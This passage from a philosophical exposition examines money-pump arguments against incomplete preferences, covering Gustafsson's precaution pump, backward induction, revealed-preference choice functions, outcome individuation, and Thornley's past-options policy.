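Only nodes 3 and 4 fit the precaution principle word for word, because the principle describes a final choice between X− and Y. Node 2 isn't a final choice, since refusing A−− leads to node 3. The agent can treat node 2 as final only by using backward induction to replace node 3 with B.

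Given precaution, this pump is forcing, because the agent takes only one step towards the loss and rationality requires that step. The exploiter gains the value of the souring every time, without the risk in the two earlier pumps of having to give up B for A.

The loss can also be larger than 1. The gap between law and poetry at 10 remains as long as law pays more than about 6.67, so the exploiter could offer law at 7.1 at node 1 and at 7 at node 2. The agent would then have to give up 2.9 of its pay in one trade.

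### Nodes that a rational agent would not reach

Backward induction involves predicting choices at every node, including nodes that a rational agent would never reach. If refusing A− is irrational, an agent at node 3 has already made a mistake. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz describe two worries about predicting what such an agent will do. The agent might doubt its own rationality and stop trusting itself to choose well later. It might also choose badly later, since irrational choices can become a habit.

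Gustafsson and Rabinowicz avoid both worries in their pump against cyclic preferences because it is *BI-terminating*, meaning that at every node, the choice that backward induction prescribes ends the sequence. The precaution pump isn't BI-terminating, because backward induction allows the agent to refuse A−− at node 2 and continue. But they note that the same weak assumptions are enough in some other decision problems, and Gustafsson shows that the precaution pump is one of them.

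The proof assumes only that, at any node the agent can reach without an irrational choice, it is rational and trusts itself to be rational at other such nodes. It has three stages:

1. Suppose the agent can reach node 4 without an irrational choice. It is then rational at all four nodes, and at node 4 it might choose either A or B−. By the precaution principle, refusing B at node 3 is irrational. But the agent has to refuse B to reach node 4, which contradicts the supposition. So at least one of the refusals at nodes 1, 2 and 3 is irrational.
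2. Suppose it can reach node 3 without an irrational choice. The refusals at nodes 1 and 2 are then not irrational, so the refusal at node 3 must be. The agent would take B at node 3, which makes node 2 a choice between A−− and B. By the precaution principle, refusing A− at node 1 is irrational, which contradicts the supposition. So at least one of the refusals at nodes 1 and 2 is irrational.
3. Suppose it can reach node 2 without an irrational choice. The refusal at node 1 is then not irrational, so the refusal at node 2 must be. The agent would take A−− at node 2, so refusing A− would lead to A−−. Since it prefers A− to A−−, refusing A− is irrational, which again contradicts the supposition.

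Refusing A− is therefore irrational. On Gustafsson's definition of irrationality, this means that rationality requires the agent to accept A−.

In stage 3 the agent would take A−− at node 2, whereas working backwards left that choice open. The two results don't conflict, because stage 3 only shows what would follow from a supposition that turns out to be false. Stages 1 and 2 need precaution, but stage 3 relies on a strict preference instead.

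In 2000, Rabinowicz published an earlier pump against cyclic preferences, in which an exploiter repeats any offer the agent refuses. According to Gustafsson and Rabinowicz, a similar proof doesn't work for that pump.

### The full set of premises

Gustafsson lists ten premises for the argument that preference gaps are irrational:

| Premise | What it contributes |
|---|---|
| Weak Insensitivity to Souring | The gap remains after a souring of at least one option |
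| Symmetry of Souring Sensitivity | The gap remains after a souring of either option, so the tree can include both A−− and B− |
| Backward induction at nodes the agent can reach without irrational choices | The agent takes its predicted later choices into account |
| Separability | Options the agent has passed up don't affect what is rational later |
| Irrationality of Single Sourings | Used to derive the precaution principle |
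| Rational Decomposition | Used to derive the precaution principle |
| Future-Choice Independence | Used to derive the precaution principle |
| Possibility of the precaution pump | An agent could face this tree |
| Principle of Unexploitability | Ending with A− violates a requirement of rationality |
| Preferential Invulnerability | Preferences that force such a violation are irrational everywhere |

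None of these is another axiom of expected utility theory, so Gustafsson can defend completeness without first defending transitivity, independence or continuity.

Someone who accepts the precaution principle outright can drop the Irrationality of Single Sourings, Rational Decomposition and Future-Choice Independence, whose only role is to support it. One can instead assume precautionary backward induction, which gives the same results in this tree and makes a separate precaution principle unnecessary. Both versions still require Separability. These shorter lists of assumptions help only with people who already find precaution plausible, since a critic who rejects it will want to see the argument for it.

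#### Preferential Invulnerability

The agent that accepts A− does what rationality requires, yet it violates the Principle of Unexploitability. This doesn't conflict with Rational Decomposition, which applies only when the agent's beliefs and preferences are not irrational. Gustafsson can therefore say that the preferences are irrational, and that the agent is irrational whenever it has them.

Preferential Invulnerability extends this verdict to agents that never face the four offers. Gustafsson argues that there is no "rational luck", by analogy with the debate about whether luck can affect how blameworthy a person is. Two people with the same preferences shouldn't differ in rationality just because one of them happens to meet an exploiter.

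The philosopher Richard Pettigrew has objected to such arguments because an agent may think it will probably never face such an exploiter. This objection would matter only if Gustafsson claimed that preference gaps lead to losses in practice, which he doesn't.

#### Whether the tree is possible

Preferential Invulnerability covers only possible situations, and some outcomes may not fit into the required tree. Gustafsson considers such a problem for cyclic preferences between populations. If a person could have come into existence only through the exact causal history that produced them, the same additional people couldn't exist at the ends of different branches.

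A similar problem could arise for preference gaps. Suppose B is having a particular child, and B− is having the same child with slightly less money. If the couple refuses B at node 3, the causal history changes, so on this view the child they could have at node 4 would be someone else, and B− would no longer be B with less money.

Gustafsson rejects this view of identity. He argues that what is essential to a person should be symmetrical in time, and that it is implausible that each person could die in only one way. Even if the view were correct, it would protect only gaps that involve who will exist, so an agent that can't choose between law and poetry could still face the pump.

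### The ruinous version

An exploiter can make the loss much larger by adding more offers at the beginning. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz describe such a scheme for an agent with cyclic preferences. The exploiter first offers to let the agent keep A for $1,000,000.02. If the agent refuses, each later offer costs one cent less, and an agent that refuses them all keeps A for free. As long as each preference in the cycle holds despite a one-cent difference in price, the agent accepts the first offer and pays $1,000,000.02.

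Gustafsson describes a similar extension of the precaution pump. The agent can either pay a large sum immediately or face a long series of precaution pumps with gradually smaller payments.

In the career example, suppose each souring reduces pay or fulfilment by 0.1. The last round offers law at 9.9, law at 9.8, poetry at 10 and poetry at 9.9. Precaution makes the agent take law at 9.9. Now add an earlier round with law at 9.8, law at 9.7, poetry at 9.9 and poetry at 9.8. The agent expects that if it refuses all four, it will take law at 9.9 in the last round. By the same reasoning, it takes law at 9.8 in the earlier round.

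Each round added at the front costs the agent another 0.1 in pay. Because law and poetry get worse together, the necessary preference gaps remain for 94 rounds. An agent facing all 376 offers would have to accept the first one, law at a pay of 0.6, although refusing every offer would leave it with law at a pay of 10.

Gustafsson's argument doesn't require a large loss. Any payment for something the agent could have kept for free is enough, because the exploitation itself shows the irrationality. But the loss in the ruinous version is harder to dismiss as trivial. That version also makes it harder to believe that rationality requires precaution, since the agent could keep its whole salary by refusing offers it never prefers to what it has.

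### Rejecting precaution

Without the precaution principle, the agent may keep A. The maximality rule allows it to refuse B− at node 4. If it is sure it would, it may also refuse B at node 3, because there is a gap between A and B. If it is sure of both refusals, refusing the first two offers leads to A, which it strictly prefers to A− and A−−. The maximality rule then requires it to refuse both offers, so the pump is no longer forcing.

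The agent may still pay if it expects to become a poet. Suppose it would certainly refuse A−− and B−, and would take B at node 3 with probability r. Refusing A− then scores 6 − 2r on the first weighting and 4 + 2r on the second, while accepting it scores 5.4 and 3.6. If r is 0.3 or less, the agent must refuse A−. If r is higher, there is a preference gap between the two options, so the maximality rule allows the agent to accept A−.

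An agent that tosses a fair coin at each node does badly. There is a gap between accepting and refusing at every node, even when it takes its later tosses into account, and its probabilities are as follows:

| Result | Probability |
|---|---|
| A− | 1/2 |
| A−− | 1/4 |
| B | 1/8 |
| B− | 1/16 |
| A | 1/16 |

It ends with a soured option 13 times out of 16, compared with half the time in the double-souring pump. Rejecting precaution therefore makes it permissible to avoid the loss but doesn't ensure that the agent does so. Thornley's past-options policy would exclude both A−− and B− here.

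### Whether the fault lies in the gap or in precaution

In the pump against cyclic preferences, the agent also pays at the first node. Some philosophers defend the agent by saying that it can't really keep A, because it can't make its later self refuse the other offers. Gustafsson replies that the argument is an objection to the agent's preferences, not to its first choice, and that the agent can't keep A because those preferences are cyclic.

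This reply is less convincing for an agent with preference gaps. The agent with cyclic preferences can't expect to keep A because it would strictly prefer to trade A for C at the last node. The agent with gaps has no preference at any node that would lead it to give up A. The only reason it can't expect to keep A is that the precaution principle forbids it to refuse B at node 3.

An agent that followed either of the two weightings throughout would also refuse to pay for law at 9. With the 0.4/0.6 weighting, it would keep law at 10. With the 0.6/0.4 weighting, it would refuse the first two offers and take poetry at node 3. An agent with a fixed 0.5/0.5 weighting would also avoid law at 9, ending with either law at 10 or poetry.

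A defender of precaution can answer that an agent with gaps needn't follow one weighting throughout. If it switches, it may end with law at 8 or poetry at 9, as the coin-tossing agent often does. This risk is real, but the cautious agent avoids it here by accepting a certain loss, when it could avoid any loss by refusing every offer. In the single-souring tree, by contrast, the cautious agent keeps A.

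The pump shows that an agent who has gaps of this kind and always follows the precaution principle can be made to pay for something it could have kept for free. Anyone who accepts the premises behind precaution therefore has a strong reason to reject gaps. But the pump gives no further support to those premises, and someone who finds gaps more plausible can treat the forced payment as evidence that one of the premises is false. Precaution also loses much of its appeal as a way to avoid exploitation, since in this tree it allows the exploiter to profit.

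If Gustafsson's argument succeeds, it doesn't require agents to have already ranked every pair of options. For Gustafsson, having a preference means being disposed to rank two options in a certain way if one compares them. Similarly, a calculator can add any two numbers without having every sum stored. This answers the worry that completeness demands too much of limited minds, but it doesn't help someone who has compared law and poetry carefully and still can't rank them.

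### A pump that does not need precaution

Preference gaps can also come from unclear evidence. Some theories allow an agent to have gaps between bets when it doesn't know the odds. Others describe agents that dislike unknown odds but have complete preferences. These agents are not vulnerable to the precaution pump, but Elga and Gustafsson designed a different pump for them.

Suppose an agent knows that a coin is fair but has unclear evidence about whether extraterrestrial life exists. It would rather win $100 if the coin lands heads than if such life exists, and it would rather win $100 if the coin lands tails than if no such life exists. These preferences are *ambiguity-averse* because the agent prefers the bet with known odds in both cases.

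Now suppose the agent will learn whether the two questions "match", meaning that either the coin landed heads and there is life, or it landed tails and there is no life.

- If they match, the bets on heads and on life pay the same, so the agent is indifferent between them. The same goes for the bets on tails and on no life.
- If they don't match, a bet on heads pays the same as a bet on no life, and a bet on life pays the same as a bet on tails. If the agent still prefers heads to life, it must therefore prefer no life to tails, which reverses one of its original preferences. If it doesn't still prefer heads to life, it has lost the other.

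So whichever way the agent would rank the bets after learning that there is no match, it can predict that one of its original preferences will disappear or reverse whatever it learns. Suppose this is its preference for heads over life. The exploiter uses the following sequence:

1. The agent starts with a bet on heads that carries a small fee. It can pay a second small fee to end the sequence.
2. If it refuses, it learns whether the questions match.
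3. It can then keep its bet or exchange it for a free bet on life.

After learning the answer, the agent would at best be indifferent between the two bets without fees. The first fee therefore makes it strictly prefer the bet on life, so it would make the exchange. But at the start it prefers the bet on heads, even with two sufficiently small fees, to the bet on life. It therefore pays the second fee, although it could have kept its original bet without paying more.

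The argument needs no precaution principle because every prediction in it rests on a strict preference, so the agent never has to decide how to prepare for a later choice that its preferences leave open. The problem is also BI-terminating, and the proof needs only the supposition that refusing the second fee is rational. The agent would then choose rationally after learning the answer and exchange its bet, which would make refusing irrational. Like the precaution pump, the argument assumes rational choice only at nodes the agent can reach without irrational choices.

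Elga and Gustafsson instead assume that the agent's preferences remain transitive and complete as it learns, and that it ignores outcomes its evidence has ruled out when it compares bets. For example, someone who learns that the winning lottery number is either 5 or 18 can compare two tickets by what they pay on those two numbers. They also assume that the agent would pay at least a small amount to avoid unknown odds. This last assumption excludes agents that care about ambiguity only to break exact ties, much as Gustafsson sets aside gaps that any souring would break.

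Completeness matters most when the questions don't match, because it then forces the agent to rank the bets on heads and on life one way or the other. This proof doesn't apply to an agent with a gap between them, but that agent faces the precaution pump. If rationality requires precaution, ambiguity-averse agents are exploitable whether or not their preferences are complete. If it doesn't, agents with gaps may refuse every offer in the precaution pump, while those with complete preferences still have to pay in the ambiguity pump.

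## Reading preferences as choice functions

In the pumps so far, a preference gap is a fact about an agent's attitudes. Many economists instead read preferences off behaviour, an approach called revealed preference. On this approach, an agent prefers a career in law to one in poetry if it chooses law when it could have had poetry. It isn't obvious what a gap would then be, because someone who can't compare the two careers still ends up in one.

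*Constructive Decision Theory* (2009) notes that completeness has often rested on the claim that "people, in the end, make choices". Danan (2005) points out in *Towards a Positive Economic Theory of Indecisiveness* that choosing x from the pair {x, y} shows that a person weakly prefers x if her preferences are complete, but not if they may have gaps, since an indecisive person has to choose something too.

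### The choice function of an agent with a gap

A choice function describes behaviour without mentioning preferences. For each menu, or set of available options, it lists the options the agent might choose. The list always has at least one member. If it has several, the agent takes one of them and the function leaves open which. In the career example, the maximality rule produces the following function, where A is law at a pay of 10, A− is law at 9 and B is poetry:

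| Menu | Options the agent might choose |
|---|---|
| {A, B} | C{A, B} = {A, B} |
| {A−, B} | C{A−, B} = {A−, B} |
| {A, A−} | C{A, A−} = {A} |
| {A, A−, B} | C{A, A−, B} = {A, B} |

Economists judge choice functions by how consistent the choices from different menus are. Amartya Sen named two of the standard consistency conditions alpha and beta.

- **Alpha.** If the agent might choose X from a menu, it might also choose X from any smaller menu that still contains X.
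- **Beta.** If the agent might choose either X or Y from a menu, then after someone adds options to the menu, it might still choose either of them or it would choose neither.
- **Weak axiom of revealed preference.** Suppose the agent might choose X from some menu that contains Y. Then whenever X is available and the agent might choose Y, it might also choose X.

The agent's choices satisfy alpha. It might choose A or B from the menu of three, and it might also choose each of them from both pairs that contain it. But its choices violate beta. The agent might choose either A− or B from {A−, B}, yet when A is also available, it might still choose B but not A−. Its choices from these two menus also violate the weak axiom, with A− as X and B as Y.

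A choice function that covers every pair and every menu of three satisfies the weak axiom exactly when the agent always chooses whatever ranks highest in some complete and transitive ranking. Beta is natural for such an agent, because it would choose either of two options only if they ranked level. An agent with a preference gap may be willing to choose either option without ranking them level. It won't choose A− from the larger menu because A is better than A−, but it may still choose B because A isn't better than B. None of these choices looks irrational when each menu is considered separately, and the money pump is supposed to show what is wrong with the pattern.

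### What the pumps now target

The weak axiom does protect an agent from the single-souring pump, even if the agent is myopic. Suppose an agent satisfies the axiom and would always choose A over A−. To make both trades, it would have to be willing to take B from {A, B} and A− from {A−, B}. Consider what it could then choose from all three options:

1. It wouldn't choose A−. The weak axiom implies alpha, so an agent that might take A− from all three might also take it from {A, A−}.
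2. It wouldn't choose B. It might take A− from {A−, B}, so if it might take B from all three, the weak axiom would let it take A− there too, which step 1 excludes.
3. It wouldn't choose only A. It might take B from {A, B}, so if it might take A from all three, the weak axiom would let it take B there as well, which step 2 excludes.

No option is left for the agent to choose, so no such agent can make both trades. This argument depends on a menu that never comes up in the pump. Choices from the three pairs alone can't violate the weak axiom, because any two of the pairs have only one option in common.

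The other pumps also work when preferences are read as choice functions. "The agent prefers X to X−" becomes C{X, X−} = {X}, and "the agent doesn't prefer Y to X−" becomes X− ∈ C{X−, Y}. The precaution principle uses only facts of these two kinds, so it can still require the agent to pay in the four-node tree.

Reading preferences as choice functions changes the conclusion. If we say that an agent weakly prefers X to Y whenever it might choose X from {X, Y}, this relation is complete by construction, because the agent must choose something from every pair. *Constructive Decision Theory* recounts that the statistician Leonard Savage secured completeness similarly, by using the relation "is not preferred to". Two options can't each be strictly preferred to the other, so this relation holds in at least one direction between any two.

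For the agent in the career example, the relation is complete but not transitive. The agent weakly prefers A− to B and B to A, but not A− to A. No agent could violate completeness under this definition, so an argument that begins from it is an argument for transitivity or for the weak axiom, not for completeness. This is true whether we describe the agent as having a gap or as stubbornly indifferent.

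### Agents that always take the same option

Now suppose the function lists exactly one option for every menu. Assume the agent takes A from {A, A−}, since otherwise its behaviour would give no reason to call A− a loss. That leaves four possible patterns of choice from the other two pairs. The last column shows what happens in the single-souring pump if the agent treats each trade as its last.

| Choice from {A, B} | Choice from {A−, B} | Ranking that fits the choices | Ends with |
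|---|---|---|---|
| A | A− | A, A−, B | A |
| A | B | A, B, A− | A |
| B | B | B, A, A− | B |
| B | A− | None | A− |

The only agent that loses chooses poetry over law at 10, law at 10 over law at 9, and law at 9 over poetry. These pairwise choices form a cycle, and they don't determine what it would choose from all three options at once.

With foresight, this agent would avoid the single-souring pump. It would predict that trading leads to law at 9, and would keep law at 10. But Gustafsson and Rabinowicz's pump against cyclic preferences would still work against it. Suppose the agent starts with law at 10 and is offered law at 9.5, law at 9 and poetry, in that order. Working backwards, it expects to end with law at 9 if it refuses the first offer. If it therefore accepts law at 9.5, it loses 0.5 that it could have kept by refusing every offer. This pump is forcing, and it doesn't need the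 precaution principle.

The double-souring pump can also become forcing. Suppose the agent takes law at 9 over poetry at 10, and poetry at 9 over law at 10. Trading at the first node leads to law at 9, and refusing leads to poetry at 9, so the agent gets a soured career either way. Here too there is a cycle, with four steps: law at 10 over law at 9, law at 9 over poetry at 10, poetry at 10 over poetry at 9, and poetry at 9 over law at 10.

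An agent that looks ahead and whose pairwise choices all follow one strict ranking ends with the highest-ranked result in any of these trees. At each final choice node it takes the higher-ranked result. At the node before, it compares the best result of each branch, and so on back to the start. If the ranking puts every option above its sourings, the agent therefore never ends with a souring of something it could have had.

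A myopic agent can miss a free upgrade even if it ranks all its options. If it ranks A+ above A and A above B, it refuses to trade A for B, so it never gets the chance to trade B for A+. Its preferences have no gaps or cycles, and it misses the upgrade because it doesn't look ahead.

### Gaps or cycles

If an agent's preference is whatever it takes from a pair, the agent has no gaps, and a money pump exploits a forward-looking agent through a cycle in its preferences instead. This is a serious problem for the claim that money pumps exploit gaps. In every run in which an agent with a gap loses, it takes B over A and then A− over B, and it would take A over A−. Someone who saw only that run couldn't tell the agent from one with a cycle.

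Over repeated runs of the same choices, a myopic agent with cyclic preferences makes both trades every time, while an agent that tosses a coin across gaps makes both in a quarter of runs. Thornley's comment on *Why Not Subagents?* treats preferences roughly as patterns in repeated choices. An agent prefers A+ to A if it reliably chooses A+, and lacks a preference between A and B if it chooses between them stochastically.

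*Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete* (2018) discusses a related definition, on which preferences are complete if they produce the same choices over time and when irrelevant details change. Observation can then refute the claim that an agent's preferences are complete. The paper cites psychological evidence that preferences are unstable even over very short periods and shift systematically with the way the options are presented. An agent with stable cyclic preferences would have complete but intransitive preferences by this definition.

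But unstable choices are not enough to identify a preference gap. An agent might also take law one day and poetry the next because it is indifferent between them or because its tastes have changed.

The economist Michael Mandler, one of the critics of completeness mentioned in *Constructive Decision Theory*, claims in the subtitle of a paper that rationality implies completeness or transitivity "but not both". The choice functions above illustrate the difficulty. Treating preferences as choices makes them automatically complete, but their transitivity then needs a defence. Transitivity is easier to accept if preferences are judgements about which option is better, but it is no longer clear why an agent must have a judgement about every pair. Gustafsson's arguments are meant to establish both requirements for a single notion of preference, so switching between these two notions partway through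 would not help.

A person's choices may also violate both requirements at once. *Ever since Ellsberg* (2026) reports both violations together in data on choice under uncertainty, and cites earlier theoretical work showing that preferences can coherently be incomplete while strict preferences form cycles. Evidence of a cycle therefore doesn't rule out gaps in a person's preferences.

### Telling indecisiveness from indifference

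Eliaz and Ok (2006), in *Indifference or indecisiveness*, argue that the preferences people reveal through choice need not be complete, contrary to common belief. They argue that an observer may be able to tell whether an agent is indifferent or indecisive, and they base a theory of choice on a weaker version of the weak axiom of revealed preference. *Ever since Ellsberg* calls this weaker version a "non-inferiority" axiom, which incomplete preferences can satisfy.

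The weakening changes "some" to "every". It concerns an option Y on a menu and the options the agent might choose from that menu.

- Under the weak axiom, the agent might choose Y too if, for *some* of those options, it might choose Y from another menu containing that option.
- Under the non-inferiority axiom, this follows only if the same is true for *every* one of those options.

The agent with a gap might choose either law at 10 or poetry from the menu of all three careers. It might also choose law at 9 when the only alternative is poetry, so the weak axiom requires it to be willing to choose law at 9 from the full menu. The non-inferiority axiom doesn't require this, because the agent never chooses law at 9 when law at 10 is available.

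An observer can distinguish indecisiveness from indifference by checking whether two options are interchangeable on other menus. The table compares the agent with a preference gap to an agent that always weights fulfilment and pay equally, and so is indifferent between law at 10 and poetry.

| Menu | Agent with a gap | Indifferent agent |
|---|---|---|
| {A, B} | A or B | A or B |
| {A, A−} | A | A |
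| {A−, B} | A− or B | B |
| {A, A−, B} | A or B | A or B |

The two agents behave alike when choosing from {A, B}. But the indifferent agent rejects A− whether the alternative is A or B. The agent with a gap rejects A− when the alternative is A but not when it is B, so A and B aren't interchangeable for it. This is the souring test applied to choices instead of reported preferences.

The test assumes that options are interchangeable when the agent is indifferent between them. The maximality rule depends only on strict preferences, so a stubbornly indifferent agent would have the same choice function as the agent with a gap, and no choice from any menu could distinguish the two.

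There is also a practical problem, since an ordinary choice shows only one option the agent was willing to take, even if there were others. *Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences* (Gerasimou, 2021) addressed this in a laboratory experiment on choices without risk by letting subjects select several options from each menu. Subjects had to choose in some treatments but not in others. A subject who selects both of two options may be indifferent or indecisive, so an observer would still have to compare choices across menus to tell which.

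### A behavioural argument for completeness

Gustafsson also defends completeness in *A behavioural money-pump argument for completeness*. RePEc, an index of economics research, lists the paper in the October 2026 special issue of *Theory and Decision* on dynamic decision theory. Elga and Gustafsson cite both this paper and *Money-Pump Arguments* for the claim that incomplete preferences make an agent vulnerable to money pumps. They also treat agents with complete preferences as immune to the set-ups in both works.

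A behavioural argument of this sort needs a notion of preference on which some observable patterns count as gaps, such as choosing unreliably between two options even after one of them has become slightly worse. If an agent counts as preferring whatever it takes from a pair, or as weakly preferring whatever it might take, then nobody's preferences are incomplete and the argument applies to no one.

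On that last notion, the non-forcing pumps become more threatening. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, an agent with a gap between A− and B isn't irrational if it takes A−, but it might never do so. If having the gap *means* sometimes taking each option, the agent will sometimes take A−. Suppose it makes each of the two trades with a probability of at least 0.1, independently of the other trade and of earlier runs. It then has at least a 1% chance of losing in each run, and a better than 99% chance of losing at least once over 500 runs. An exploiter could predict this loss without the precaution principle, but would need many runs and goods cheap enough to swap.

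The calculation assumes that the agent chooses from {A−, B} inside the tree as it would if offered that pair alone. A behavioural definition can't guarantee this. In Thornley's comment, the agent chooses stochastically only when the available trades don't form a money pump. When they do, it follows the Caprice Rule and avoids the loss. Its choices outside money pumps still show a preference gap, but an exploiter can't profit from it.

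### Inconsistent behaviour that no pump catches

Cubitt and Sugden (2001), in *On money pumps*, asked whether money-pump arguments justify the standard consistency conditions on behaviour. They thought this question had remained open partly for lack of a suitable framework. They formally defined invulnerability to money pumps and added a requirement of "maximal opportunism", so that an agent couldn't pass the test merely by turning down opportunities. They found that behaviour can satisfy both requirements while violating all of the standard consistency conditions.

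An agent can make inconsistent choices and still avoid loss. Suppose it takes B over A, A− over B and A over A− when offered only one pair. In a decision tree, it lists every outcome it could reach, discards any that is a souring of another, and follows a path to one of the rest. If the tree leads to A, A− and B, it chooses A.

Its choices from pairs form a cycle. They also violate alpha and the weak axiom, since it takes A from all three options but B from A and B alone. Yet it keeps A in the single-souring tree, and in Gustafsson and Rabinowicz's tree it never pays for law at 9.5, because it discards every soured version of law at the start. In the single-sweetening tree it never settles for A, which is a souring of A+, though it may end with B. An exploiter who had tested it on pairs would wrongly expect to profit.

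Cubitt and Sugden give two further conditions. Together with maximal opportunism, these imply that the agent's choice function comes from a complete and transitive ranking and satisfies the sure-thing principle. Under this principle, which is closely related to independence, outcomes that two options share don't affect the choice between them. So the case for consistency must defend whatever extra conditions connect an agent's choices in one situation with its choices in another, as well as appeal to exploitation.

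One could fairly object that the agent in the example is strange, since nothing seems to explain why removing law at 9 should make it switch from law at 10 to poetry. But this objection doesn't show that the agent is exploitable. It is also weaker against an agent with a preference gap, because the presence of law at 10 gives that agent a reason to reject law at 9.

### From menus to trees

The example works because the agent responds to the whole tree. A choice function that takes only menus as inputs can't represent this. At node 2 of the single-souring tree, the menu is {A−, B}, and the function selects the same options from it whether or not the agent has just turned down A. Anyone who applies such a function at every node therefore assumes separability in describing the agent, before arguing for it.

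We can instead use a function D that takes a tree and one of its nodes and returns the set of moves the agent might make at that node. Separability is then an additional condition, which D may or may not satisfy. It requires the agent's possible moves at a node to be the same as if the part of the tree that begins there were the whole tree.

One natural function on trees violates it. Elga and Gustafsson describe a principle that Hammond called consequentialism. It says that a sequence of choices is acceptable exactly when the corresponding plan would be acceptable in a "flattened" version of the problem, where the agent chooses among all its plans at once. Flattening the single-souring tree gives the menu {A, A−, B}, from which the agent with a gap might choose A or B. The plan to trade once and keep B is therefore acceptable, but the plan to trade twice, which yields A−, isn't, so the agent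 must keep B at node 2. If the tree had begun at node 2, flattening it would have given {A−, B}, and the agent could have chosen either.

The conflict comes from the violation of beta, since A− and B are both acceptable in the smaller menu, but only B remains acceptable when the menu is enlarged to include A. If a choice function satisfies the weak axiom, the choices it prescribes for this tree are compatible with those it prescribes for the part that begins at node 2. An agent with a preference gap has to give up either separability or the choices prescribed by treating the whole tree as a single menu.

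*Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents*, a forum post about Gustafsson's pump against cyclic preferences, suggests looking at the full tree instead of treating each trade as the last. An agent that does this can still lose if it starts afresh at each node. Elga and Gustafsson call an agent naive if it takes the first step of the plan it now likes best without asking whether it will carry the plan out. A naive agent with a preference gap may set out to become a poet, reach node 2, consider only what remains of the tree and take law at 9.

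Two agents may even choose with the same probabilities from every menu and still get different outcomes in the tree. Suppose one agent tosses a coin whenever it chooses between options separated by a preference gap. The other tosses a coin once each morning and follows either the ranking A, A−, B or the ranking B, A, A− all day. If they are offered one menu a day, both take A from {A, B} half the time and A− from {A−, B} half the time. Both always take A from {A, A−}, and both choose A and B equally often from {A, A−, B}.

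In the single-souring tree, the agent that tosses a coin at each node ends with law at 9 in a quarter of runs. The agent that tosses its coin in the morning never does if both offers come on the same day, because it refuses the first trade on days when it favours law and the second on days when it favours poetry. An exploiter couldn't work out which agent to approach from a full record of what each chooses from single menus, and how often.

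## Letting permission or preference depend on past options

An agent with a preference gap could avoid losses in decision trees by letting the options it has given up affect its later choices. Its preferences might change, so that law at a pay of 9 becomes less attractive once it has given up law at 10. Or its preferences might stay the same while what it is permitted to choose changes, so that it must refuse law at 9 even though it doesn't prefer poetry. Gustafsson rejects both defences.

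### Treating what might have been as part of the outcome

The first defence is modelled on an example of Broome's, which Mamou (2018) discusses in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*. Maurice prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, visiting Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to staying at home. These preferences look cyclic. But Maurice says that staying at home would make him look like a coward if the alternative were mountaineering. If staying at home instead of mountaineering is a different outcome from staying at home instead of visiting Rome, his ranking has no cycle. He ranks home instead of Rome first, then Rome, then mountaineering, then home instead of mountaineering.

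An agent with a gap between law at 9 (A−) and poetry (B) could use the same strategy by preferring poetry to law at 9 *when it could have had law at 10*. At node 2 of the single-souring tree, it would then strictly prefer B and keep it, so the exploiter would get nothing. Its gap between A− and B would affect only choices in which it hadn't given up anything better than A−.

This strategy can be used to excuse almost any choice, which Broome calls the emptiness problem. If any difference in the alternatives is enough to count one outcome as two, no pattern of choices violates transitivity. The dean's candidate, who paid $60 to end up with the original contract, could then defend the cycle in the same way.

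Broome suggests two remedies. One treats outcomes as different only if the difference makes it rational to prefer one to the other. The other allows finer distinctions but requires indifference between outcomes when the difference doesn't justify a preference. Either way, Maurice has to defend caring about cowardice. Some differences easily justify a preference. In Amartya Sen's example, a guest takes a big apple over an orange and an orange over a small apple, but politely takes the small apple when the only other choice is the big one. Taking the big apple and leaving the host the small one is a different outcome from taking it and leaving an orange.

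Gustafsson thinks that Broome's first remedy, individuation by justifiers, goes wrong with preference gaps. Suppose law and poetry are so unlike each other that rationality requires a gap between them. It would then be irrational to prefer either, so Broome's principle would count the two careers as the same outcome. Gustafsson replaces it with this principle:

**Individuation by Rational Indifference.** Two outcomes count as the same if and only if rationality requires indifference between them.

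Gustafsson argues that an agent is not permitted to care, for its own sake, that it could have had law at 10. At node 2, law at 10 is gone whatever the agent does, so its loss is a sunk cost. Paying for something is irrational when one could keep it for free, but it needn't be once the free option is gone. Gustafsson adds that calling the concern a second-order preference for sticking to plans changes nothing, because an agent's overall preferences should already include everything it cares about.

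At the first node, before it has given anything up, the agent could try to apply its dislike of being pumped. Discussing the pump against cyclic preferences, Gustafsson replies that the agent can't rationally expect to keep A and should treat it as already lost. This reply is weaker against an agent with preference gaps, since only the precaution principle stops that agent from expecting to keep A.

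History can matter to an outcome in other ways. Machina describes a mother who has one treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She is indifferent about who gets it but would rather toss a coin than simply choose. Once Abigail has won the toss, the mother prefers to give her the treat. Gustafsson replies that the mother cares about fairness, and that a treat given fairly is a different outcome from one given unfairly.

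A defender of gaps could say something similar about regret. Suppose a lawyer on 9 who had turned down 10 would be miserable about it every day. The misery is a real part of the outcome, and counting it doesn't require treating a sunk cost as a reason. But the regret would have to be as bad as losing about 2.3 points of pay before law at 9 stopped being hard to compare with poetry. An agent that feels less regret than this still has a gap at node 2, so regret protects only some agents.

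Perhaps the agent should decide which differences matter. In a 1996 reply to Broome, Dreier argued that Maurice's preferences are rational if he really cares about how the options are paired. We can test this by asking whether he would rank staying at home when he could have visited Rome above going mountaineering, although he could never face that choice. Mamou objects that passing the test is neither necessary nor sufficient. Someone else might have the same apparent cycle because she feels homesick in Rome when she could have stayed at home, and the test would miss her reason, which is about being in Rome. Mamou concludes that decision theory takes the agent's description of its outcomes as given and provides no way to judge whether the description is legitimate. If so, money pumps threaten only agents that don't care about what they have turned down, unless some further theory rules out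 caring about it.

### The past-options policy

Thornley's past-options policy forbids choosing anything strictly worse than an option the agent previously turned down. It does not change the outcomes or the agent's preferences. At node 2 of the single-souring tree, the agent refuses A− because it turned down A earlier, not because it prefers B to A−.

Thornley argues that the policy never requires the agent to act against a strict preference if the agent has transitive strict preferences, knows the offers in advance, and uses backward induction. Suppose the agent has turned down X and now has to choose between Y and Z.

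1. Because it looked ahead, it wouldn't have come to this node if both Y and Z were worse than X.
2. Suppose the policy now requires it to act against a preference. For example, the policy forbids Y because X ≻ Y, which leaves only Z, although Y ≻ Z.
3. By transitivity, X ≻ Z.
4. Both Y and Z are then worse than X, which contradicts step 1.

According to Thornley, the proof extends easily to trees with more outcomes.

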